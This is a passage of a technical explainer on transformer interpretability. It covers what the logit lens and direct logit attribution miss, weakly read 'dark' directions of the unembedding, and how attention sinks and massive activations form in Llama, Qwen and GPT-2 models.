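# Can models compute in directions that the logit lens cannot see?

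## What does the logit lens read, and what can it miss?

The logit lens takes an internal state from the middle of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and lists the words the model would predict if that state were the last one. Researchers use it to follow how a prediction develops from layer to layer. The lens can miss some features of a state because they barely affect the step that turns states into predictions, though later layers may still use them. How much of a model's computation relies on such features matters to anyone who wants to check its reasoning by reading its internal states.

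### From text to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

For each token of the text the model keeps a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. At the outset this vector encodes little more than which token stands at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2, 48 in the largest), each with two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position on its own; its individual units are the neurons. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it,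 so after layer ℓ the vector is a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ) + (MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ)

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. A layer writes by adding a vector, and any later layer can read that vector unless something in between deletes it. Because the channel has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, different layers can exchange information along different directions without interfering with one another.

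An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares the current vector with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and computes a score for each. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then gathers information from the positions in proportion to their weights. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of this attention although the heads have little use for its content. Because the weights must sum to one, a head must still distribute its full attention when no position is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how the unused attention tends to collect on a few such tokens.

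After the last layer, a final normalization brings the vector to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Meta's Llama models use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. Both then scale each coordinate by a learned gain. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for each vocabulary token, multiplies the result. Each row produces one number, the logit of its token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

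### The lens and its uses

The logit lens applies these closing steps to a vector from any layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), mostly with examples from the largest GPT-2. The first layers often gave nonsense, somewhat later layers gave words of the right grammatical type, and by the middle of the network the model's final top prediction was usually among the top candidates. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on "oregressive".

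The architecture does not guarantee that the logit lens works. A network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, undo the rotations at the end and compute the same function. The lens would then return gibberish for every layer but the last. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained models mostly do not do this. Each layer adds to its input, so the easiest thing to learn is to leave the existing coordinates alone. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist wrote that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

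One of its examples suggests what the lens might miss. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" in two successive sentences about what the word can mean, and the model had to produce the second "plasma" by copying the first. At the position where it made this prediction, the word ranked low until the very last layers, even though the repetition is plain from the input. An addendum noted that the first "plasma" remained fairly prominent in the lens at its own position through many layers, so a late attention head may have copied it from there. The lens reads one position at a time, so a low rank at one position does not show what the model represents at another.

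The technique has since become routine. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for instance, studies models that fail at counting characters, and projects their states before each attention and MLP block to find where the network suppresses the correct count. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers also apply the projection to single attention heads, single neurons and automatically extracted features, not only to whole residual-stream states. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) projected a model's weights, which doesn't require running the model on any text. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the change in its weights, they obtained words that express opinions about films.

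### Direct logit attribution

Scoring a single component in this way is called direct logit attribution. The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so once the scale of the final normalization is fixed, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the initial embedding. A head whose output points along the unembedding row for "bottom" contributes a positive term to the logit of "bottom".

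The credit covers only part of what the head does. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the split in one line, leaving out normalization. If a is the head's output and R(a) is everything that the later parts of the network compute, then

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

Direct logit attribution measures the first term. The second can reinforce it, cancel it or do something unrelated.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a case of cancellation in a small four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write roughly its negative, together removing about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped those heads from reading the first head's output, 91% of the vector survived the third layer's attention step, compared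 with 12% in a normal run. Presumably the output had served its purpose and was removed to free space in the residual stream.

Direct logit attribution misses the deletion because it credits the early head for a vector that is erased before it reaches the output. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it credited the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit stayed the same when the researchers fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, so the head was not responding to the prompt. Over a sample of ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. This is one head in one small model, so it does not show how common the problem is, but it does show that a legible reading can be wrong about a component's role. The later paper *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) guards against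 this by projecting the output weights of single neurons and comparing the result with the effect of removing the neuron.

### Strong, weak and null directions

Erasure makes the lens report content that does not matter. The opposite error, silence about content that does matter, has a precise source in the unembedding. W_U amplifies some directions of the residual stream much more than others, and the singular value decomposition shows which. It factors the matrix as

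W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, written v_1, v_2 and so on up to v_d, are perpendicular directions of length one in the residual stream, which has d dimensions. These are the singular directions. Σ holds one non-negative number for each, its singular value σ_i, in descending order. The columns of U, written u_i, are patterns of logits, also perpendicular and of length one. Multiplying a state h by the unembedding then comes to

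W_U h = σ_1 (v_1 · h) u_1 + σ_2 (v_2 · h) u_2 + … + σ_d (v_d · h) u_d

W_U multiplies the state's component along each singular direction v_i by the singular value σ_i, then adds that much of the matching pattern to the logits. Moving the state one unit along v_i therefore changes the logits by a vector of length σ_i. In practice, researchers first fold the learned gain of the final normalization into W_U so that the decomposition covers both.

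An exact null direction of a matrix has a singular value of zero, so a component along it has no effect on the output, however large the component is. GPT-2's unembedding matrix, with 50,257 rows and 768 columns, need not have any such direction. LayerNorm does create one, because it subtracts the mean, which cancels any number added equally to every coordinate. This doesn't cause the logit lens to miss any computation, because GPT-2 also applies LayerNorm before every attention and MLP block, so no later layer can read that direction either.

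An effective null direction has a singular value close enough to zero to be treated as zero in practice. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports about a dozen in the smallest GPT-2, where the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. This is striking because the model has only 768 dimensions with which to tell 50,257 tokens apart, yet training left some of them unused for that purpose.

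Other directions affect the logits only weakly. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values as the part of the residual stream that the logit lens is most likely to miss, and named it the dark subspace by analogy with dark matter. In Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it comprises 256 of 5,120 directions. Because the cutoff is by rank, some of those 256 singular values may not be near zero. In the smallest GPT-2, the same rule would select 38 directions, about three times as many as in the effective null space that Stolfo and colleagues found there.

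Models seem to differ in how sharply the unembedding concentrates on a few directions. Elhage and colleagues reported that in their larger models the embeddings and unembeddings occupied a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which left most of the residual stream free for other uses. Cancedda found that Llama 2's unembedding has one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that declines only at its very end. This suggests that Llama 2's unembedding reads most directions with some strength and only a small minority barely at all.

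A direction's effect on the logits also depends on how far the state extends along it. The effect is the singular value times that extent, so a state that extends a hundred times further along a weak direction can change the logits as much as an ordinary state does along a strong one. A large singular value doesn't guarantee a change in the prediction either, because if a direction raises every logit by the same amount, softmax cancels the change.

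### A worked example

Suppose a model has a residual stream with three coordinates and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. It applies RMSNorm without a learned gain, then an unembedding whose rows are (1, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0) for B. After normalization, the first coordinate is the logit of A and the second is the logit of B. The third coordinate is an exact null direction of the unembedding.

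Two different inputs put the model in the states (1, 0.8, 3) and (1, 0.8, −3). Both states have a root mean square of 1.88, so normalization gives (0.53, 0.42, 1.59) and (0.53, 0.42, −1.59). In both cases, the logits are 0.53 for A and 0.42 for B, so the lens reads 53% for A and 47% for B.

If a later layer adds half of the third coordinate to the second, the first state becomes (1, 2.3, 3) and the second state becomes (1, −0.7, −3). (To keep the sums short, this layer reads the state without normalizing it first.) After the final normalization, the model gives B a probability of 64% for the first state and A a probability of 71% for the second. The difference between the two outputs comes entirely from the third coordinate, which was already present in the earlier states and was three times as large as the largest coordinate the lens read.

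The zero is not essential. If the row for B were (0, 1, 0.01), the lens would give A 52.3% for the first state and 53.0% for the second, a gap that nobody scanning a list of top tokens would notice, and the later layer would work just as before. The choice of 3 and −3, on the other hand, matters a good deal, because it gives both states the same length. With a third coordinate of 0 the root mean square would be 0.74, the logits would be larger, and the lens would put A at 57%. So even an exact null direction can affect a reading, through the normalization. It changes how confident the reading is and leaves the order of the tokens alone. (Under LayerNorm the two original readings would also differ slightly, since the two states have different means.)

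### Five blind spots

The example isolates one way in which the lens can miss content. There are at least five:

- Content can lie along directions with small singular values, as the third coordinate does above. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, note that the lens overlooks such components inherently.
- The middle of the network can store content in other coordinates than the output uses, so that later layers have to translate it first. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and corrected lenses try to repair the mismatch.
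- A component can act through the final normalization, by lengthening the vector and so shrinking all the logits together. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that do this, and direct logit attribution gives them little credit because it holds the scale fixed.
- Some content has no single token to name it. That can be a word which the vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "photoperiodism", an example from the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, or an instruction for which no word exists.
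- Attention patterns decide which positions a head draws on, and Elhage and colleagues show that this choice is separable from what the head then moves. The lens reads only the vectors, so it can show what arrived at a position but not where it came from.

These failures look different to someone using the lens. Content in a weakly read direction leaves almost no trace in the readout. If a layer instead uses different coordinates from the final layer's, its content may well lie along directions with large singular values, and the lens then assigns high probability to irrelevant tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes such uninterpretable readouts in earlier layers and attributes them to the assumption that all layers share one set of coordinates. Of the two problems, only the weakly read directions can be computed from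 the unembedding weights alone, without running the model.

### Decodable information and used information

Information is decodable from a state if some procedure can recover it, and a model uses that information if changing it would change what the model does next. The logit lens is one of many decoding procedures. Barez and colleagues stress that it can show at most that information is present in the state, not whether later layers use it.

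A model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be decoded from it. In the three-coordinate model, the third number can be read directly. Removing the later layer leaves that number just as decodable, but the model no longer does anything with it. The head that seemed to promote "bottom" is an example from a real model, since projecting its output gives a clear answer even though other heads later delete that vector. A model may also use information that a particular decoder fails to find, in which case the failure reflects a limit of the decoder.

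Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for such failures on a larger scale, using six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and twelve simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, capital cities and past tenses. For each task, Nadaf computed a function vector, which is the average residual-stream state on prompts with worked examples of the task minus the average on prompts without them. Adding this vector to the state on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model successfully although the lens had not found the answer at any layer. Only 3 showed the reverse pattern, which Nadaf had expected to find, where the lens could read the answer but the vector failed to steer the model to it. Success on either measure required only 10% accuracy, and the lens only had to place the answer among its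 top ten tokens. Some vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy gave an incoherent list of tokens when Nadaf projected them through the unembedding.

Nadaf applied the lens to states before adding the vector, so later layers may have computed those answers only because the vector was added. The results therefore don't show that the models had already computed the answers where the lens could not detect them. For most tasks, steering also counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens reading counted only if the answer appeared at a single position. The incoherent projections are more informative, because they show that a direction can have a large and specific effect on behaviour even when its projection onto the vocabulary gives no idea of what that effect will be.

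To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the state and run the rest of the network. One way is activation patching, which copies part of the state from one run into another. A clear effect shows that the model uses the information. A lack of effect is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route, as Barez and colleagues point out in discussing experiments that delete information.

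## Do language models write into directions that the output barely reads?

Every language model that researchers have examined closely writes into directions that the output barely reads. Cancedda began this line of work with a study of Llama 2's dark subspace, the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. A language model has to carry some information about a text as a whole across many tokens, and Cancedda guessed that it could store this information in the dark subspace without disturbing the choice of the next word. Cancedda found strong signals there, but the most important ones are at the first position and serve as an attention sink.

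### Which components can write there

Cancedda studied the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all before instruction tuning, and began with their weights. An attention head or an MLP writes to the residual stream through an output matrix, which holds one vector for each of the component's internal units. If those vectors are w_1 to w_n, the component's capacity to write along the singular direction v_i is

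c_i = √((v_i · w_1)² + (v_i · w_2)² + … + (v_i · w_n)²)

The same sum over the vectors of an input matrix gives the capacity to read along v_i.

These capacities vary greatly between components. In the 70B model, some attention heads write most strongly into the dark subspace, while others write more to other parts of the spectrum. In the 13B model, the output matrix of the first MLP has large values at the weakest directions.

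A model may not use what its components write into the dark subspace, though. A component with nothing useful to add might have learned to write there because its output does little harm. If this explains the dark content, deleting it should not make the model worse at predicting text. Cancedda tested this by deleting the content and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

### Filtering the layer-3 MLP

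To delete content selectively, Cancedda divided the singular directions, from strongest to weakest, into 20 bands of equal size. A filter that keeps the first k bands replaces a vector h with

F_k(h) = (v_1 · h) v_1 + (v_2 · h) v_2 + … + (v_m · h) v_m, where m = k·d/20

The filter removes only the dark content at k = 19 and nothing at k = 20. Cancedda applied it either to the output of one MLP or to the whole residual stream after one layer, then ran the remaining layers as usual. Cancedda measured the damage by the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The test text was 405 English web prompts totaling 13,268 tokens. For comparison, Cancedda also removed equal numbers of directions from a random orthogonal basis.

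In the 13B model, filtering the output of the MLP in layer 0 or layer 3 did far more damage than filtering that of any other MLP. For layer 0, the loss recovered steadily once the filter kept about 40% of the directions. That MLP therefore has most of its effect through directions that the unembedding reads well, even though its weights also equip it to write into the dark subspace. For layer 3, the loss stayed high even when the filter kept 95% of the directions, and recovered only when the last band was restored.

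Cancedda also tried a gentler filter, which removes only content that is dark to both the unembedding and the embedding matrix that supplies each token's starting vector. It projects a state onto both sets of weak directions in turn and subtracts the result. Applied to the layer-3 MLP, this filter still hurt the model more than random removal did. Applied to the whole residual stream, it hurt more than random removal until somewhere between layers 20 and 25. So the network depends on this dark content long after layer 3.

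### One vector at the first token

The state of the first token explains most of this. Llama 2 starts every text with the same marker, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its state is the same at each layer for every prompt. Cancedda plotted the length of this state layer by layer, separating the dark part from the rest. The state is unremarkable until the layer-3 MLP adds a very long vector that lies almost wholly in the dark subspace and dominates the state for most of the network. In the last few layers, MLPs and attention heads together erase this vector and replace it with one that encodes which tokens tend to open a text, since the model has to predict the opening token at that position.

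A filter on the layer-3 MLP deletes this vector before later layers can use it. Heads in those layers use the vector to absorb surplus attention, since what they copy from it is small and mostly dark. Without it, that attention goes to other tokens and brings back irrelevant content. The damage spreads from one position to every position that attends to it.

The other two models behave similarly. In the 7B model, the layer 1 MLP writes the vector. In the 70B model, the vector forms in two steps, at layers 2 and 8. It is dark with respect to the unembedding but not the embedding.

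Other researchers found the same event by looking for extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tracked massive activations, which are single coordinates of the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 of the 7B model and layer 4 of the 13B model, which seem to be the layers Cancedda numbers 1 and 3, counting from zero. In the 7B model they stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *House of Cards* (2024) found a single early jump that lasts almost to the final layer in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral, and a similar pattern with a few extra jumps in Phi-3. Gemma 2 clearly did not follow this pattern. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations in the Llama and Qwen families and traces how they lead to attention sinks. These results support the idea that Cancedda's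 vector also appears early and persists in other models, but they don't show how much of it lies in the dark subspace there, because a large coordinate need not lie in that subspace.

The vector's persistence is odd, because any later layer could subtract it. To explain it, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) extended Cancedda's analysis of weights in *Which the Eye Fears*. They compared how strongly each matrix reads massive coordinates with how strongly it reads the others, in three Llama-type models of up to 2.56 billion parameters and in Qwen3-1.7B. Later layers kept writing to the massive coordinates but read them weakly, and a layer whose output hardly depends on a coordinate cannot correct it. The paper's term for this, "read-blindness", is a little strong. Its scores imply that even in the layer that read a typical massive coordinate least, the attention value matrices, which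 determine what a head copies, gave that coordinate between 28% and 43% of the average squared weight.

### Swapping dark content between prompts

The filters described so far act on every token at once, so the sharp dependence on the last band could come from the first token's sink vector, from dark content at the other tokens, or from both. To separate these, Cancedda kept each token's own content in the first k bands and replaced its content in the remaining bands with that of the token at the same position and layer in a different prompt.

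The swap doesn't change the first token, because its state is identical in every prompt. Every other token gets dark content from another text. When Cancedda deleted the dark content instead, the loss improved sharply once tokens kept their own last band. With the swap, that sharp improvement disappeared, though it should have remained if the models stored important facts about each text in the dark subspace. Cancedda then filtered only the first token, and the sharp improvement returned. Cancedda concluded that the primary function of the dark subspace is to make attention sinks possible.

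This explains the sharp step convincingly, but it is weaker evidence about the other tokens. The absence of a step means only that the last band was not much more important than its neighbours. It could still be as important as any other 5% of the directions. The swap also gave each token real dark content from the same position in another prompt, so it would preserve anything that the dark subspace holds in common across prompts, such as information about position.

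Removing a function that matters only occasionally can also leave the average loss almost unchanged. Suppose some dark feature is needed for one token in a hundred, and that without it the model gives the correct token a tenth of its former probability. The loss on those tokens rises by 2.3, but the average rises by only 0.023, less than 1% of the 13B model's normal loss of 2.47.

The test text was not well suited to checking Cancedda's original guess either. Its 405 prompts contained 13,268 tokens, an average of about 33 each, so the test could not detect information that a model carries over hundreds of tokens.

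### Sparing the sink

If the sink accounts for most of the damage, then a filter that spares the dark subspace should delete much of the rest without much harm. Cancedda built filters that keep the first k bands and the last one, and remove those in between. Removing a quarter of all directions this way after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 24% on geometric average. That is noticeable, but the model still works. The general result also held on a sample of programming code and in the other two model sizes.

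The difference shows in the filtered models' text. Cancedda gave the 13B model a prompt about a baby tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, and removed 20% of the directions after layer 10. With the filter that deletes doubly dark content, the model soon produced nothing but "the, the, the". With random directions removed, it wrote two short sentences about tuatara before its output deteriorated. With the sink-preserving filter, it wrote a fluent news item. The contrast is less clear at layer 3, where random removal also led to gibberish.

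Cancedda's explanation for the repetition is that attention heads mostly copy content from earlier tokens, and without a sink to attend to, they copy when they should not. This explanation fits the rest of the evidence, but the published samples come from only two prompts, and Cancedda did not measure the copying directly.

### The swap on newer models

Kuleshova and colleagues ran an experiment much like the swap on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They never changed the first token, and they measured specific abilities as well as the average loss.

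One of these abilities was copying, tested on sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, so that a model could predict the second half only by looking back at the first. Over four consecutive layers, the researchers replaced each token's dark content with that of the corresponding token in another sequence. As a control, they swapped a band from the middle of the spectrum that was wide enough to do equal damage on Wikipedia text. In Qwen, dark swaps starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 brought copying accuracy close to zero, while the control left it largely intact. In Llama, the dark swaps reduced accuracy less, but still more than the control did.

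In Llama, excluding the first and last four layers, the control bands had to include between 760 and 1,426 mid-spectrum directions to damage ordinary prediction as much as 205 dark directions did. So even by average loss, dark content at ordinary tokens mattered several times as much per direction as mid-spectrum content. Cancedda's swap on Llama 2 did not show this. The newer experiment used different models and disturbed a different number of layers at once, among other changes, and nobody has yet established which change explains the different results.

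The researchers then tested whether the dark content helps a model use a text it has been given. In one data set, a passage about the film *Crocodile Dundee* names Gyanendra of Nepal as its star, and the model has to give that answer instead of Paul Hogan, the true answer it learned in training. Other data sets ask simple factual questions with no passage. This time the researchers shuffled the dark content among the tokens within each text, in layers 20 to 23. The table gives the share of examples in which the model preferred the target answer, which is the passage's answer in the first two rows and the true answer in the last three.

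| Test | Qwen: intact | Qwen: middle shuffled | Qwen: dark shuffled | Llama: intact | Llama: middle shuffled | Llama: dark shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities (no passage) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (no passage) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
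| Celebrities (no passage) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen, shuffling the dark content nearly eliminated the preference for the passage on NQ-Swap but barely affected factual recall. Llama showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Shuffling made the remembered answer more likely, but it also made an unrelated answer, found in neither the passage nor memory, more likely by almost the same amount, so the models were not simply reverting to remembered answers. Strengthening the dark part of the state made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama the gain faded with further strengthening.

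Kuleshova and colleagues present this as evidence against Cancedda's view that the dark subspace mainly serves the first-token sink, but the two sets of results conflict less than that suggests. Cancedda's claim was about what dominates the average loss in Llama 2, and the newer work shows that other tokens can need their dark content for a particular task even when the sink is untouched. What that content does is still unclear. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that it helps direct attention heads to the right places. It might also include further sinks, since Cancedda found that heavily attended later tokens have unusually large dark components. Shuffling would move those sinks to the wrong positions.

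The same models also put much more of their final state into these directions than chance would predict. A vector in a random direction would have about 22% of its length in any given 5% of the dimensions. On Wikipedia text, Kuleshova and colleagues measured 58% of the state's length in these directions at the last layer of Llama, and 77% at the last layer of Qwen.

### Detectors and text embeddings

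Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, used the decomposition to detect false answers. They trained a small neural network on only the dark part of a model's final state and tested it on short factual questions. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. It scored 89.4% with Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions. The same method scored 59.5% with randomly chosen singular directions, so the weakest directions seem to hold specific information about whether an answer is right.

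Hu and colleagues call these directions the "reasoning subspace" because they assume that a state consists of content for the next word plus a record of the model's reasoning, and they define the reasoning part as whatever the unembedding ignores. They report that removing the weakest directions from the final state leaves the top-ranked tokens in place, but Xu (2026) found in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that such a removal in Llama-3.1-8B changes the top token more often than random removals of equal length do. Recalling a fact also takes little reasoning, so the detector could just as well be picking up the model's confidence. The confidence neurons described by Stolfo and colleagues write into weakly read directions too.

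Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied text embeddings in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, for use in search or in grouping similar documents. Language models produce rather poor ones, and when the researchers read these vectors with the logit lens, they mostly got common words such as "the" and "in". To find out where these words come from, they constructed a state whose logits match the overall frequencies of words, and removed one singular direction at a time. The logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most when they removed one of the strongest or one of the weakest directions.

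This is a fact about the unembedding, not about any state that a model produces. The constructed state extends further along weak directions to give them their share of the logits, so the singular values cancel out. The result therefore shows only that the logit patterns at both ends of the spectrum strongly affect common words. In the practical test, which used real states, Wu and colleagues deleted both ends from the embeddings of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. The average score over 49 data sets rose for every model, by as much as 14.1% for the smallest. Because they removed the two ends together, the gain could come mainly from removing the strong directions, and the test does not show how much removing the dark ones contributed.

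## Why do attention sinks form and persist?

The long vector at Llama 2's first token is part of a pattern that many language models share. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found it while trying to run models on texts of unlimited length, such as a chat that lasts all day. An attention head stores a key vector and a value vector for every token so far. The key's dot product with a query computed from the new token gives the attention score, and the head copies the value in proportion to the resulting weight. This store, called the cache, grows with the text, so an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

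That works until the first tokens drop out of the cache. On a 65,000-token book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that always gave ten tokens an equal chance would score 10.) When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

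Above the bottom two layers, the heads of Llama 2 7B consistently give the first token a large share of their attention. That token's term therefore makes up much of the softmax denominator, so evicting it inflates the weights of all the other tokens. Xiao and colleagues argued that the first tokens take on this role because every later token can attend to them.

The oldest token left in the cache does not take over as the attention sink. Its key and value were computed when other tokens came before it. When the researchers recomputed the whole window for every new token, the oldest token became a true first token and the model predicted well again, though it ran slowly. Being first must therefore change how the network processes a token.

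### How a first token becomes a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the change step by step. A first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of one, and the attention step reduces to a fixed linear map that is the same for every text. In the early layers, this map turns the token's state towards a direction s that one MLP amplifies enormously. In Llama-type models, each unit of an MLP multiplies two linear readings of its input, so the output can grow with the square of the input. For a massive coordinate k,

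output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the normalized state and λ_k is an unusually large gain. The researchers placed every token of the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, at least 98% of the tokens produced massive activations there, and the exceptions were mostly rare characters that training had hardly touched.

The first token's state becomes almost the same vector whatever the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked this in Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker, so the first token can be any word. After layer 7, where the massive activation appears, the first token's state pointed in nearly the same direction for inputs from quite different tasks.

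Normalization removes most of the remaining difference between words at the first position. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and RMSNorm rescales every state to a length of 64. If the first token has two massive coordinates, 2,000 and 1,000, and all its other coordinates are around 1, normalization divides everything by about 35. The massive coordinates become 57 and 29, and the others become 0.03. Two different words at the first position therefore enter the next layer as practically the same vector.

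Since a head computes its keys from normalized states, the first token's key is nearly constant too, varying along only one or two dimensions. A sink forms only in heads that learn queries closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, which makes them attend to the first token by default.

An experiment on Llama 3.2 1B confirms part of this chain. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one coordinate of the first token, normally 8.81, controls whether the early MLP produces massive activations.

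Setting it to −7.5 or lower removed the massive activations, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%. A substantial sink remained, so massive activations cannot be the only thing that sustains it.

The same arithmetic makes a whole text look compressed. In the example above, the first token's state has a squared length of about 5 million, against 4,096 for an ordinary state of length 64. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the direction of that one state then accounts for about 55% of the total squared length. A stretch of middle layers in which a few directions dominate like this is called a compression valley. Shi and colleagues credit Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues with a theory that traces both the valleys and the sinks to massive activations. But when one token dominates the measurement, the other 999 states could still be as varied as before.

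### Sinks without massive activations

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested whether sinks and massive activations depend on each other by training a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that treat the first token as a sink.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
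|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Fixed gate on each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Input-dependent gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

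Normalizing each block's output before adding it to the residual stream cut the largest activation to about a seventh of its size but left the sinks almost intact. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so it cannot turn one huge coordinate into a nearly constant vector. In the model trained with it, the first token still became the sink, and did so in more heads. Conversely, when the training loss covered only later positions, activations grew tenfold while most of the sinks disappeared.

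So a sink can form without the long vector that Cancedda found in the dark subspace. Sinks in standard models do use such a vector, which the paper attributes to how these models normalize. Heads do need enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others, which would explain why very narrow heads hardly form sinks.

### A task that forces a sink

Massive activations may be optional, but softmax attention cannot solve some tasks without a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a simple task. Each input begins with a start marker that has no content. The other tokens carry random numbers, and a randomly placed one is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the start marker. It must output zero everywhere else.

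The theorem for a single attention layer shows that, for any small ε, if a model's worst-case error is low enough, the layer must put at least 1 − ε of its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger. This holds for all but an arbitrarily small share of inputs.

A sink forms because the head must output zero at some positions and an average of the ordinary tokens' values at the trigger. Its attention weights must sum to one, so it can output zero only by giving the ordinary tokens almost no weight or by giving them values close to zero. The values can't be close to zero, because they must preserve the tokens' content for the average at the trigger. The head also can't rely on the values of different tokens to cancel out, because it must output zero even early in the text, where there is only one ordinary token. It therefore has to put almost all its weight on the start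 marker, whose own value can be zero.

With ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one, a single layer can solve the task exactly with no attention on the start marker. Ran-Milo also trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens, and the softmax models formed strong sinks while the ReLU models formed none.

For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. It also covers only attention layers, without the MLPs of a real language model. Still, some heads in real models behave much like the solution to this task. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and one in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but attends to the first token in Wikipedia text.

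### Why later layers leave the vector in place

None of this explains why later layers do not subtract the massive activations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to how weakly those layers read the massive coordinates, which they measure for each matrix and coordinate k with an erasure score:

erasure_k = 1 / (1 + r_k)

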